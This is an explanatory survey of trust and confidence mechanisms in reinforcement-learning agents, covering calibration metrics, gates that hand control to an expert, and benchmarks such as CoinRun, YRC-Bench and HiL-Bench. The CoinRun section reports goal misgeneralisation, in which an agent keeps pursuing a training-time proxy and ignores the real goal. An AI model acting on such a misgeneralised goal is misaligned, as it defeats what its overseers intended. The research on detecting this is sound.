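# Learned trust in reinforcement learning agents: how it generalises and how it goes wrong

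## What a learned trust mechanism is and how its errors are measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and scoring the results. At each step the agent observes part of its surroundings, such as the picture on a game screen, and picks an action. The environment then changes and may return a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the function that picks actions from observations, and training adjusts it to increase total reward over time. Many agents also have a critic, a second learned function that predicts future reward (or, in some designs, future danger) from a state or an action. Some also have a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to actions, so the agent can simulate a course of action before taking it.

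Any of these parts can be wrong. A policy will pick an action even in a room unlike any it met in training, and a critic will assign that action a value, but neither output shows how much experience it is based on. Some researchers have therefore added a component that calculates how far the agent should rely on one of its own outputs and uses the resulting number to change what the agent does or learns. The component is a trust mechanism and the number is a trust weight, usually between 0 and 1. Papers use many other names for it, including confidence, doubt, uncertainty and meta-trust. Whatever the name, the practical difficulty is much the same, because the agent has to use its trust in environments other than those where it learned it.

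### What the mechanism reads, outputs and controls

Three questions pin down a trust mechanism: what it reads, what number it outputs, and what that number controls.

Trust mechanisms vary in their inputs. A mechanism may read the current observation and the proposed action. It may also read something internal to the agent, such as how evenly the policy spreads probability over the available actions, or a history, such as the critic's recent prediction errors. The choice of inputs limits what the mechanism can detect. For example, a mechanism that reads only past errors in a given state has no data when the agent first enters that state.

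The mechanism usually produces a single number. In some designs, this number estimates the probability that an action will succeed. In others, it only tends to be higher for better outputs, so a weight of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of success.

The most direct way to use a trust weight for control is to set a threshold. When the weight falls below it, the agent stops relying on its own output and either halts or hands control to a human, an expert policy or a safe controller. The weight can also affect training. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) studies policies that turn images and written instructions into actions. Its trust estimates affect how often training replays a chunk of imagined experience and how much that chunk counts in the policy update.

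*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides its mechanism in nearly the same way. A monitor tracks signs of how coherently the agent is learning, such as drift in the policy. A trust estimator turns those signs into a weight between 0 and 1, and a regulator multiplies each learning update by that weight, so an experience with weight 0.2 moves the agent's parameters a fifth as far as it would with weight 1. The weight measures trust in the feedback the agent receives, which may be corrupt, but it is based on evidence from inside the agent.

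A number that does not affect the agent's behaviour is not a learned trust mechanism. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), for example, uses a separate probe to prompt a language-model agent for the probability that it is justified in declaring a task complete, but the agent does not use the answer to decide when to stop or which tools to use. The metrics described below still apply to such probes.

Two neighbouring literatures use the word "trust" differently. One concerns people's trust. For example, *Do You Trust the Process?* (2025) describes an agent that estimates how much each member of a community trusts the institution behind its decisions, and updates the estimate whenever someone accepts or refuses a service. The other concerns agents' trust in one another. In *Towards Machines that Trust*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) had agents learn to trust another player in the trust game,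 a standard task in behavioural science. The agent does not assess its own output in either case.

### Trained functions and adaptive rules

A trust weight that changes over time may come from a trained function or from a fixed rule that a designer wrote. With a fixed rule, only the output changes.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trust mechanism of the trained kind. Its world model takes a state and an action and outputs an amount of evidence for each possible next state. A formula converts the total evidence into doubt. With the constant set to 2, doubt is 2 divided by the sum of 2 and the total, so no evidence gives a doubt of 1, two units give 0.5, and 198 units give 0.01. Trust is essentially 1 minus doubt. The mechanism counts as trained because the model learns how much evidence to output. One part of the training objective rewards predictions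 that fit what the agent goes on to observe, and another part pushes evidence towards zero, so evidence should remain only for combinations of state and action that the agent has tried.

Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, instead set trust by a rule based on the variance of recent errors in value prediction. If the variance is below its own running average, trust rises by a small fixed step; otherwise it falls by a larger one. Trust stays between 0 and 1 and helps to set the learning rate. *CADENT* (2026), a method for transferring knowledge to a student agent, similarly calculates trust from prediction errors, but does so separately for each pair of state and action. It passes a running average of the size of the student's errors for that pair through an S-shaped curve. Trust is close to 1 when the average is well below a preset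 level, exactly 0.5 at that level, and close to 0 far above it.

Both rules respond to experience, so the agent loosely "learns" to trust itself, but no training process revises the rule when that trust proves misplaced. The difference matters once the environment changes. A trained function can pick up regularities that no designer thought of, but also accidents of the training environments, such as the agent tending to succeed in rooms with a door on the left. A fixed rule cannot overfit in this way, but its input may mean something else in the new setting or may not exist yet. For example, *CADENT*'s running average has no errors to summarise for a pair that the agent has never visited.

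### Four cases

Once there is a threshold, every output falls into one of four cases.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust above the threshold** | Sound reliance | Overtrust |
| **Trust below the threshold** | Distrust | Sound caution |

Overtrust means relying on an output that turns out to be wrong, and distrust means rejecting one that would have been right. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for language-model agents, calling the two errors overconfident failure and underconfident success. How much harm each error does depends on the setting, so counting errors is not enough to determine which mechanism is better.

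Overtrust is easier to observe than distrust because the agent acts and fails. With distrust, the fallback takes over and the agent's own action never runs, so there is usually no record of whether it would have worked. To count cases of distrust, an experimenter has to run the rejected actions anyway, which is straightforward in a simulator but often infeasible on a physical robot.

In a long task, it can be unclear whether a single step was right, because a step that looks successful may cause a failure ten steps later. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that whether a step achieves its local goal may depend on later events, and that labels for single steps are often unavailable. Any figure for overtrust or distrust therefore depends on how the experimenter chose to label steps.

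### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and the experimenter lets all of them run. The trust mechanism gave 60 actions a weight of 0.9, and 45 of those succeeded. It gave the other 40 a weight of 0.4, and 30 of those succeeded.

The mechanism trusted one group of actions too much and the other too little. Actions with a weight of 0.9 and actions with a weight of 0.4 both succeeded 75% of the time. The two errors nearly cancel in the average, so a reader who compared only mean trust (0.70) with the overall success rate (0.75) would conclude that the mechanism is sound and slightly too cautious.

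Calibration is agreement between trust weights and observed rates of success. In the definition that Lin and colleagues give, a score is calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the outputs into bins by trust weight, takes the gap between mean trust and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins. In the example there are two occupied bins:

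ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.4| = 0.09 + 0.14 = 0.23

A perfectly calibrated mechanism would score 0, but the score also depends on the bins. Putting all 100 actions into a single bin would give an ECE of 0.05 for the same data, which is the gap between the two averages. Less extreme choices also matter. Lin and colleagues note that the number of bins, and whether they have equal width or hold equal numbers of predictions, can change which method scores best.

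The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between the trust weight and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. The 45 trusted successes contribute 0.01 each, the 15 trusted failures 0.81, the 30 distrusted successes 0.36 and the 10 distrusted failures 0.16. These sum to 25, for an average of 0.25 over the 100 cases. The score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts. The first measures miscalibration and is 0.0625 here. The second reflects how unpredictable the outcomes are at the given success rate and is 0.1875. The third, resolution, measures how well the weights separate easy cases from hard ones and is subtracted from the score. It is zero here because both groups succeeded equally often, so the other two parts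 add up to 0.25.

Resolution is related to discrimination, the other property a trust weight should have. Discrimination is how well trust weights rank successes above failures, regardless of their absolute level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the probability of winning a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. An AUROC of 1 means that every success ranks above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

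The example has 75 successes and 25 failures, which make 1,875 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher weight in 450 pairs, the failure has the higher weight in another 450, and the remaining 975 are ties. *Agentic Self-Awareness* gives half credit for a tie, which makes the AUROC exactly 0.5. The formula printed in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts only the pairs in which the success has the higher weight. On these 100 actions it would return 0.24, as if the mechanism ranked outputs backwards. Ties are rare when weights vary continuously but common when an agent reports round numbers.

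At a threshold of 0.5, the agent relies on the 60 actions with weight 0.9 and rejects the 40 with weight 0.4, making 15 errors of overtrust and 30 of distrust. The actions it relies on succeed 75% of the time, the same rate as with no trust mechanism. Moving the threshold does not raise this rate. Below 0.4, the agent relies on every action and makes 25 errors of overtrust, and above 0.9, it rejects every action and makes 75 errors of distrust.

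A trust mechanism can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, or the reverse. The table compares the mechanism in the worked example with two hypothetical alternatives applied to the same 100 actions.

| Trust weights | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4, as in the example | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 15 overtrust, 30 distrust |
| 0.75 for every action | 0 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 25 overtrust |
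| 0.3 for each success, 0.2 for each failure | 0.58 | 0.38 | 1 | 75 distrust |

The constant weight of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the agent decide which actions to avoid, a caveat that Lin and colleagues attach to calibration in general. The mechanism in the last row has by far the worst ECE and Brier score, but it is the only useful one of the three, because it makes no errors when its threshold is lowered to 0.25. ECE and the Brier score therefore suit only weights intended as probabilities, whereas AUROC suits any score that ranks outputs, which is the reason *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives for preferring AUROC.

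In real systems, too, calibration can improve without discrimination improving. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks and asked each agent after a task how confident it was. Calibration was noticeably better in the recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on a customer-service benchmark but not on a set of general assistant tasks, where it had become worse in some of the newest models. Someone who looked only at calibration would have wrongly concluded that the agents were getting better at telling which of the general assistant tasks they would fail.

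*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent's mean confidence in its wrong answers, which measures overtrust directly, without a threshold. This figure is best read alongside the agent's mean confidence in its right answers. In the worked example both are 0.70, and the mechanism is useless more because the two means are equal than because of their level.

Good scores on these metrics for single actions don't guarantee good scores for whole tasks. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that depend on the same flip of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a trust weight of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each. Multiplying the two weights gives 0.25 for the task, but the true probability of success is 0.5 if both steps need heads and 0 if one needs heads and the other tails. An agent's steps often share a cause of failure, as when misreading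 a map makes every later turn wrong.

### What counts as a new layout

A layout is the arrangement of walls, objects and goals in one instance of an environment. Two families of test environments have made it easy to produce many new layouts.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games for measuring generalisation. A program generates each level from a random seed. In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 levels in the easy setting or 500 in the hard setting, then plays levels drawn from the full range. In almost all the games, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In a variant with a fixed sequence of training levels, agents became competent at the first several levels,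 but a test on random sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. These experiments measured the policy's score and involved no trust weight, but they make it risky to assume that a trust function trained on a few hundred levels has learned anything more general than its policy has.

MiniGrid, which the Farama Foundation maintains, is plainer. The agent is a triangle on a two-dimensional grid, and the tasks involve navigating mazes and handling doors, keys and boxes. According to *Rank the Episodes* (2021), most MiniGrid environments generate a different room for every episode. The agent receives a partial view of the grid and a line of text, the "mission", which states the goal.

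A new layout is one kind of distribution shift, the general term for a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later. Three other kinds are easy to confuse with it:

- **Appearance.** Repaint a dead end and leave its walls in place, and the right action is the same as before, though the picture is not. A trust function that reads pixels may lower its weight for no good reason.
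- **Dynamics.** The environment responds differently to the same action. Farama Foundation's *MiniGrid Documentation* lists a "Stochastic Action" wrapper, an add-on that makes the effect of the agent's choices partly random. The room can look entirely familiar while the agent's actions fail more often, which invites overtrust.
- **Goal.** The room and its rules are unchanged, but the mission now names the box and no longer the key. Actions that were right become wrong, and a trust function that does not read the mission has no means of registering this.

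Experiments do not always test changes in layout and appearance separately. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) notes that a Procgen seed can change the navigational layout, the visual appearance and the starting positions of objects all at once. When trust fails on a new Procgen level, the cause may be any of these changes or a combination of them. MiniGrid allows a cleaner test because an experimenter can move the walls while keeping the colours, rules and mission fixed.

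Even a change of layout alone can affect calibration and discrimination very differently. Suppose that in the training rooms a mechanism gives 60 actions a weight of 0.9 and 40 a weight of 0.4, and that the success rates are exactly 90% and 40%. In new rooms the weights stay the same, but the task is harder and the success rates fall to 60% and 10%. ECE rises from 0 to 0.30, and the number of overtrusted failures at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 6 to 24, but AUROC falls only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.75.

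## Asking for help when the agent's own policy looks unsure

Most policies already produce numbers that look like trust weights. To pick an action, a policy assigns a probability to each one, and it may put nearly all the probability on one action or spread it over several. A designer can treat an even spread as a sign of doubt and have the agent hand control to an expert when the doubt passes some level. The rule that decides who acts is called a gate, and the expert is called the fallback.

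A gate that reads the policy's probabilities is attractive mainly because it is easy to add, even to an agent that has finished training. Some earlier researchers instead trained agents to ask for help. Vandenhof (2020), for example, made asking an extra action that carried a penalty. Such training usually needs an expert on call or labels that mark dangerous states, and the gate needs neither. Its drawback is that the policy's probabilities were not trained to predict whether an action will succeed.

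### From a score to a request for help

In a game with a fixed set of actions, a policy network outputs one number per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared five scores that a gate can compute from these numbers. The table shows these scores for an imaginary agent with four actions in three situations.

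| Score | Logits 3, 1, 0, 0 | Logits 1, 1, 0, 0 | Logits 6, 4, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Margin (top probability minus the next) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Entropy (−Σ *p* ln *p*) | 0.67 | 1.28 | 0.67 |
| Top logit | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Negative energy (ln Σ *e*^logit) | 3.21 | 2.01 | 6.21 |

Entropy is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1.39 when four actions share it equally, so high entropy means doubt. For the other four scores, a low value means doubt. All five scores indicate the most doubt in the middle situation, where two actions tie. They differ on the other two situations, because adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the top logit and the negative energy. Those two scores could therefore detect a general drop in the logits on unfamiliar levels, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a drop.

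Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, also tried using the probability and the logit of the action the agent sampled as scores. A policy that samples its actions will sometimes pick an unlikely one, and these scores detect this even when the policy strongly favours another action.

All of these scores measure how strongly the policy prefers an action, not whether the action is right. The tie in the middle column may occur at a fork where both routes lead to the goal, in which case asking for help would be distrust. The strong preference in the left column may be a habit from training that no longer works, in which case acting on it would be overtrust.

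The scores come in different units, so a threshold of 0.5 would mean something different for each. Both studies set the threshold as a percentile instead. In the CoinRun study, Trinh and colleagues ran the agent on training levels, recorded its score at every step and sorted the results. If there are 1,000 recorded steps, the 20th percentile of top probability is the value that 200 of them fall below. On a new level, the agent asks for help whenever its top probability is below that value.

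A gate can also detect unfamiliar inputs instead of using the action probabilities. Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), an anomaly detector, trains a neural network to map familiar examples into the smallest possible sphere. The farther a new input lands from the centre, the higher its anomaly score, and the agent asks for help when the score is above a threshold. The input may be the raw screen image or the agent's hidden features (the activations inside its policy network). In either case, the score measures novelty, which is not the same as the risk of failure.

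### Asking too late in CoinRun

Trinh and colleagues tested these gates on a failure that an agent is unlikely to notice by itself. In CoinRun, a Procgen game, the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels, so heading right earned the same reward as heading for the coin. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, but the agent ignored it and kept heading right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards.

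The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. To stand in for a human supervisor, Trinh and colleagues trained a second PPO agent, the expert, on levels with the moved coin. When the gate's score crossed the threshold, the expert chose the action for one step, and the gate then checked again. Each experiment covered 1,000 level seeds. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and any other outcome earned 0.

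An agent can usually do better by asking for help more often, so a fair comparison has to hold the amount of help constant. Trinh and colleagues therefore plotted average reward against the percentage of steps on which the agent asked, and compared gates at the same percentage.

The agent did better with help than without it when it used any of the five scores based on action probabilities or logits to decide when to ask, even if it asked very rarely. There was no significant difference between the five. But the policy usually looked unsure only after the agent had made its mistake, so the agent asked too late. It made most of its requests at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

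Trinh and colleagues also found that a threshold at the 20th percentile of the training scores led to requests on about 20% of steps in the test levels, and that other percentiles matched in the same way. This match would be expected if nothing had changed between training and testing, but the agent was failing at its task even though its scores were spread much as they had been in training. Someone monitoring the overall rate of requests would have seen no sign of trouble. The comparison is not exact, because help from the expert also changed which states the agent visited.

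The Deep SVDD detector barely improved on the action-based scores when it took raw images as input, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better with the agent's hidden features as input, and the agent asked for help throughout the level. But Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin.

They then compared every gate with one that ignores the situation and asks with a fixed probability at each step. Random asking significantly outperformed the action-based scores and did about as well as the Deep SVDD gates. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the reason is timing, which a small calculation makes plausible. If the agent spends ten steps near the coin and asks with 10% probability at each step, the chance that it asks at least once during those steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a gate also asks on 10% of all steps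 but makes every request at the far wall, that chance is zero.

Random asking is the right baseline for any gate because it measures how much help improves results when the timing is left to chance. Every confidence score tested in CoinRun beat the unaided agent, which would have looked like a success for the scores without this baseline. The comparison with random asking shows that the expert was useful but that the scores were a poor way to decide when to ask. The scores may even have measured the agent's doubt accurately, and that doubt was probably greatest at the wall, but it was a poor guide to where help would change the outcome.

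### Whether the network represents the coin

To find out how much better a gate could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two comparison gates directly on the test levels. Each was a small policy, trained with PPO, that chose between the agent's action and the expert's. A deployed gate could not be trained this way, because its designer would not have the test levels in advance. One comparison gate took the raw image as input, and the other took the agent's features from the penultimate layer of its network, just before the action scores. Both did far better than asking at random, and better than the expert playing alone.

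The two gates asked in different places:

| Input to the comparison gate | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The gate that read images called the expert only when the coin was present. The gate that read the agent's features tended to call the expert near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. Many test levels had the coin on a ledge, so this worked well even without information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all, and that this is why gates based on the agent's internal state did so poorly.

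The inference is plausible because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the network could earn full reward without encoding the coin separately. The Deep SVDD result is consistent with this, since its requests did not follow the coin either. But the evidence is indirect. The comparison gate learned whatever earned reward, and once asking near ledges earned a lot of reward, using a faint coin signal may have added little. The gate's failure to use the coin is therefore weak evidence that the network did not encode it.

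The request rates do not show whether the features encode the coin itself. The gate requested help less than half as often when the coin was present, so the features are statistically related to the coin's presence. But they could easily be encoding scenery, such as the terrain in the parts of a level where coins appear. Trinh and colleagues also took features from only one layer. Earlier layers, closer to the image, could still encode the coin even if later layers discard it as irrelevant to the choice of action.

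A direct test would be to train a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from the features whether the coin is present, then try it on unseen levels with and without the coin that have similar terrain. The inference would be wrong if the probe succeeded, and much stronger if it failed at every layer. Trinh and colleagues report no such probe.

Even if the features contain no trace of the coin, that cannot fully explain why the ordinary gates failed. The comparison gates used the same features and still performed far better than random asking, so the features held enough information for a good gate. Unlike the comparison gates, the ordinary gates had no experience of where help is useful in levels with a moved coin.

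Trinh and colleagues also conclude, more broadly, that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward. One game with one redundant object is weak evidence for a claim about an algorithm, particularly as training with the coin in varied positions would have made the coin relevant. Their practical advice, to tailor the asking strategy to how the agent was trained, does not depend on the broader claim.

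### Nineteen environments and no best gate

The CoinRun result could have been peculiar to one game. Danesh and colleagues, who include all four people behind the CoinRun study, built YRC-Bench ("yield or request control") to check this kind of result more widely. The agent first learns its tasks without an expert. At test time it faces changed tasks, and a gate decides at each step whether the agent or the expert acts.

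| Suite | Environments | Change between training and test | Expert | Agent's unaided return, as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 3 | Larger or altered rooms, such as a locked-door task that grows from 5×5 to 8×8 squares | PPO agent trained on the test rooms | 12–43% |
| Procgen | 11 | Easy levels to hard levels | PPO agent trained on the hard levels | 17–55% |
| CLIPort (a robot arm following written instructions) | 5 | New object shapes and colours | Rule-based program | 24–74% |

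The study covered 19 environments and more than 2,600 trained policies. It compared 23 methods, counting variants. Five were the scores in the first table. Seven were Deep SVDD gates with different combinations of raw observations, hidden features and action probabilities as input. Four were simple rules: always ask, never ask, toss a fair coin, or ask with a fixed probability tuned in advance. The last seven were oracle gates trained by PPO on the test tasks, like the comparison gates in CoinRun. Danesh and colleagues ran each method on 1,600 test tasks per environment and scored it on reward minus a penalty for help, averaged over a range of penalties.

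No method had the best average score in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that good performance in one environment may not carry over to another, and they advise trying several methods. The methods may also be nearly interchangeable. When the researchers compared the logit-based scores as a group with the Deep SVDD scores, the logit-based scores were better in one environment, Deep SVDD was better in two, and the groups tied in the other 16. With so many ties, chance strongly affects which method comes first.

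Random asking was again a strong baseline, outperforming Deep SVDD in several environments when its probability was tuned in advance. The CoinRun result therefore seems less likely to be specific to the coin and the wall. A study of a new gate is also hard to interpret if it reports only an improvement over the unaided agent.

Ordinary gates came close to the oracle gates in three environments. In the MiniGrid task with a locked door, a threshold on the top logit was enough. In LavaGap, another MiniGrid task, where the agent must cross a room through a gap in deadly lava, the margin score and one version of Deep SVDD came closest. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the lava cleanly separates confident moves from uncertain ones. In Climber, a Procgen game, the scores computed from logits statistically matched the oracles.

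Two of these three environments are simple grid rooms that change mainly in size and arrangement. This is modest evidence that a confidence score can remain useful in a new layout when the dangers look much as they did in training. The five robot-arm tasks were much harder for the gates, and in each one even the weakest oracle beat every ordinary gate. The gap was smallest in the task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, where the weakest oracle scored 0.83 and the best ordinary gate scored 0.73.

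The oracle gate experiments also test the CoinRun finding about features more broadly. In 15 of the 19 environments, gates did better when their input included raw observations than when they relied only on the agent's features or action probabilities. The advantage was clearest in Procgen and the robot-arm tasks and negligible in MiniGrid. Danesh and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent trained only to do its task does not learn useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty.

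The count of 15 out of 19 is less decisive than it sounds. It appears to record which of the seven oracle variants scored highest in each environment, and four of the seven had raw observations among their inputs. If all seven were equally good, one of those four would still come first in about 11 environments, which is only slightly fewer than 15. The finding also concerns gates that learned on the test tasks. A gate that reads raw images and learns only on training levels could just as well come to rely on the scenery of those levels.

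### Setting the threshold with a weakened agent

Someone has to choose the threshold before the agent meets the new levels, and the training levels are a poor guide because the agent does well there and seldom needs help. Danesh and colleagues' solution is to do a practice run in which the agent acts as the expert.

They first train a weakened copy of the agent. For MiniGrid and Procgen, the copy gets half the training. For the robot arm, it learns from 10 demonstrations instead of the full agent's 100. The weakened copy then attempts the training tasks and can ask the fully trained agent for help. This reproduces the expected test conditions, in which a weak agent often fails its tasks and can call on a strong helper.

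The procedure for choosing a threshold is as follows:

1. Run the weakened copy on 64 training episodes and record its confidence score at every step.
2. Take every tenth percentile of those scores, from 0 to 100, as a candidate threshold.
3. Run the rehearsal with each candidate and keep the one with the best result after the charge for help.
4. Use that threshold for the real agent and the real expert on the test tasks.

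The same procedure tunes the probability for random asking. Collectively, the methods tuned this way beat the untuned rules (always ask, never ask, toss a coin) in 14 of the 19 environments. In the other five, tuning a threshold or a probability in advance gave no advantage over those rules.

The rehearsal is only informative if the weakened copy fails about as badly on the training tasks as the real agent will on the test tasks. To measure this, Danesh and colleagues divide the copy's average return on training tasks by the real agent's average return on test tasks. The ideal ratio is 1, and they report good results for ratios up to 5. The method is unsuitable for games so easy that half the training is enough to master them, because the copy hardly needs help and the rehearsal is a poor guide to the test. Danesh and colleagues use only 11 of Procgen's 16 games and do not name any that they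 excluded for this reason, so it is hard to tell how often the method would fail elsewhere.

To compute the ratio, a designer must also know in advance roughly how well the agent will do on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a minimal assumption, since no prediction is possible without some knowledge of the test conditions. But even a rough figure may be hard to get for a robot about to enter an unfamiliar building.

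A more serious concern is that the copy and the real agent fail for different reasons. The copy fails because it is only half-trained, and such a policy is likely to spread its probability across many actions when it does not know what to do. The real agent may fail on a new level because it confidently applies a habit that no longer works, as in CoinRun when the coin is moved. A threshold that catches the copy's hesitant mistakes can therefore miss the real agent's confident ones, even when the two agents' average returns are matched.

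Danesh and colleagues checked the rehearsal by replacing it with a perfect one that used the real expert and the real test tasks. In most environments the results hardly improved, so the rehearsal was already choosing reasonable thresholds from those available. The main exceptions were CoinRun and Bossfight, a combat game. The CoinRun result shows that the rehearsal can go wrong, but it does not confirm the worry about confident mistakes, because this benchmark used harder levels instead of moving the coin as the earlier study did.

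Danesh and colleagues next left out the rehearsal and replaced the thresholds with a neural-network gate trained on the test tasks. Performance rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that the main limitation is the form of the gate. A single score with a single cut-off cannot express a rule such as "ask near ledges but not near walls".

This conclusion goes a little further than the experiment, because the replacement gate could express more complicated rules and had also practised on the test tasks. Training the same neural network in the rehearsal, with the weakened copy, and then trying it on the test tasks would separate the two effects. Danesh and colleagues expect overfitting to be a greater risk for more expressive gates and warn that their rehearsal may not be reliable enough to prevent it. We therefore don't know whether such a gate would help when it has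 to learn on one set of levels and work on another.

### Longer handovers and imperfect experts

In the CoinRun study, the expert took over for one step at a time, which is a poor way to help an agent that has already passed the coin. The expert moves the agent one step back, the policy becomes confident again, and the agent may turn round and head for the wall. Trinh and colleagues list longer periods of help as future work.

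An established remedy in robotics is to use different conditions for starting and ending a handover. A gate might call the expert when the top probability falls below 0.4 and return control only once it rises above 0.7. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026) credits this design to an earlier method, LazyDAgger, which used it to reduce switching. The paper applies the design to robots that follow written instructions. A general policy acts by default, and specialist policies, each trained by reinforcement learning for one phase of a task, can take full control, give it back and take it again later. The specialists replace the human helper, so a long handover does not use up anyone's time.

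Another option is to leave the agent in control and correct its actions. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026), a detector classifies each state as familiar or as one of several known kinds of shift. In familiar states, the original controller's action is used unchanged. For each known kind of shift, a small expert trained for that kind adds a correction to the action. This protects the controller's behaviour where it already works, but it depends entirely on the detector classifying states correctly. If the detector classifies a changed state as familiar, the agent gets no correction. Detection may be easy for the shifts in that study, but it is not easy in CoinRun, where the change that mattered was a few pixels wide.

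All these arrangements assume the fallback is better than the agent. The experts in YRC-Bench performed well and answered every request. Danesh and colleagues say they chose such experts to isolate the question of when to ask. Real fallbacks are often worse. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) points out that the controllers supplied with industrial machines are rarely optimal, and that engineers typically tune them on a model that does not match the machine in use. It compares ways of learning from such experts under a common protocol, including how well each handles an expert's flaws.

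An imperfect expert would change the comparison with random asking. A badly timed request to an expert who is nearly always right wastes some of the expert's time but rarely does damage. If the expert is wrong in certain situations, however, a random request may replace a good action with a bad one. A gate would then have to estimate the reliability of both the agent and the expert, but every score described above concerns only the agent or its observations.

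### Training an agent to ask

The comparison gates in CoinRun suggest that experience of when help improves results is more useful than a confidence score that arises as a by-product. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that such experience can transfer in language-model agents. The study gave coding agents tasks in software engineering and database queries, and built "blockers" into every task, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information that the agent discovers only as it works.

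In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. A separate language model compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the agent receives the missing information. Otherwise, it receives a fixed reply that the question is irrelevant.

The main measure, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of blockers that the questions resolved:

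Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has three blockers. An agent that asks two questions and resolves two blockers has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, for a score of 0.80. If it asks ten questions to resolve the same two blockers, and eight are irrelevant, its precision drops to 0.2 and its score to 0.31. An agent that guesses without asking has a recall of 0. The measure penalises both overtrust and needless asking, and it doesn't require a record of what would have happened if the agent had acted alone.

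Leading models completed 75–89% of the tasks when they were given all the information at the start, but only 4–24% when they had to work out for themselves what was missing and whether to ask. Some held confident but wrong beliefs and did not notice that anything was missing. Others recognised that they were uncertain and made the error anyway, so a better confidence signal would not have been enough for them.

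Elfeki and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, using a reward based on Ask-F1. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of work. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone, not just rules of thumb for one domain.

The transfer is encouraging, but it may have a simpler explanation. Every task in the benchmark contains blockers, so a model could improve in both domains by learning that something is always missing and that it should keep looking until it finds out what. That habit would produce needless questions outside the benchmark. Adding tasks with no blockers, where the model should ask no questions, would show whether it had learned this habit.

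## Trusting estimates of value and danger

A critic is a more natural source of self-assessment than a policy's probabilities, because the critic is trained to predict the rewards the agent later collects.

Critics predict two main quantities. The state value, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from state *s* if it follows its current policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action *a* first. Both usually discount later rewards, so a reward *k* steps away counts for γ^k of its full amount, where γ is slightly below 1. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage. Suppose a policy chooses evenly between going left, worth 8, and going right, worth 4. The state value is 6, so left has an advantage of +2 and right an advantage of −2.

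Some agents rely on these predictions completely and always take the action with the highest Q. A PPO agent uses them only in training, where it raises the probability of actions that had a positive advantage. To get a trust weight from a value critic, a designer has to convert its output from units of reward to a number between 0 and 1. This is easy in a game where the only reward is 10 for finishing, because without discounting, a state value of 7 means an estimated 70% chance of finishing. A danger critic, which predicts accidents, can output a number between 0 and 1 directly, and one minus that number can serve as a trust weight.

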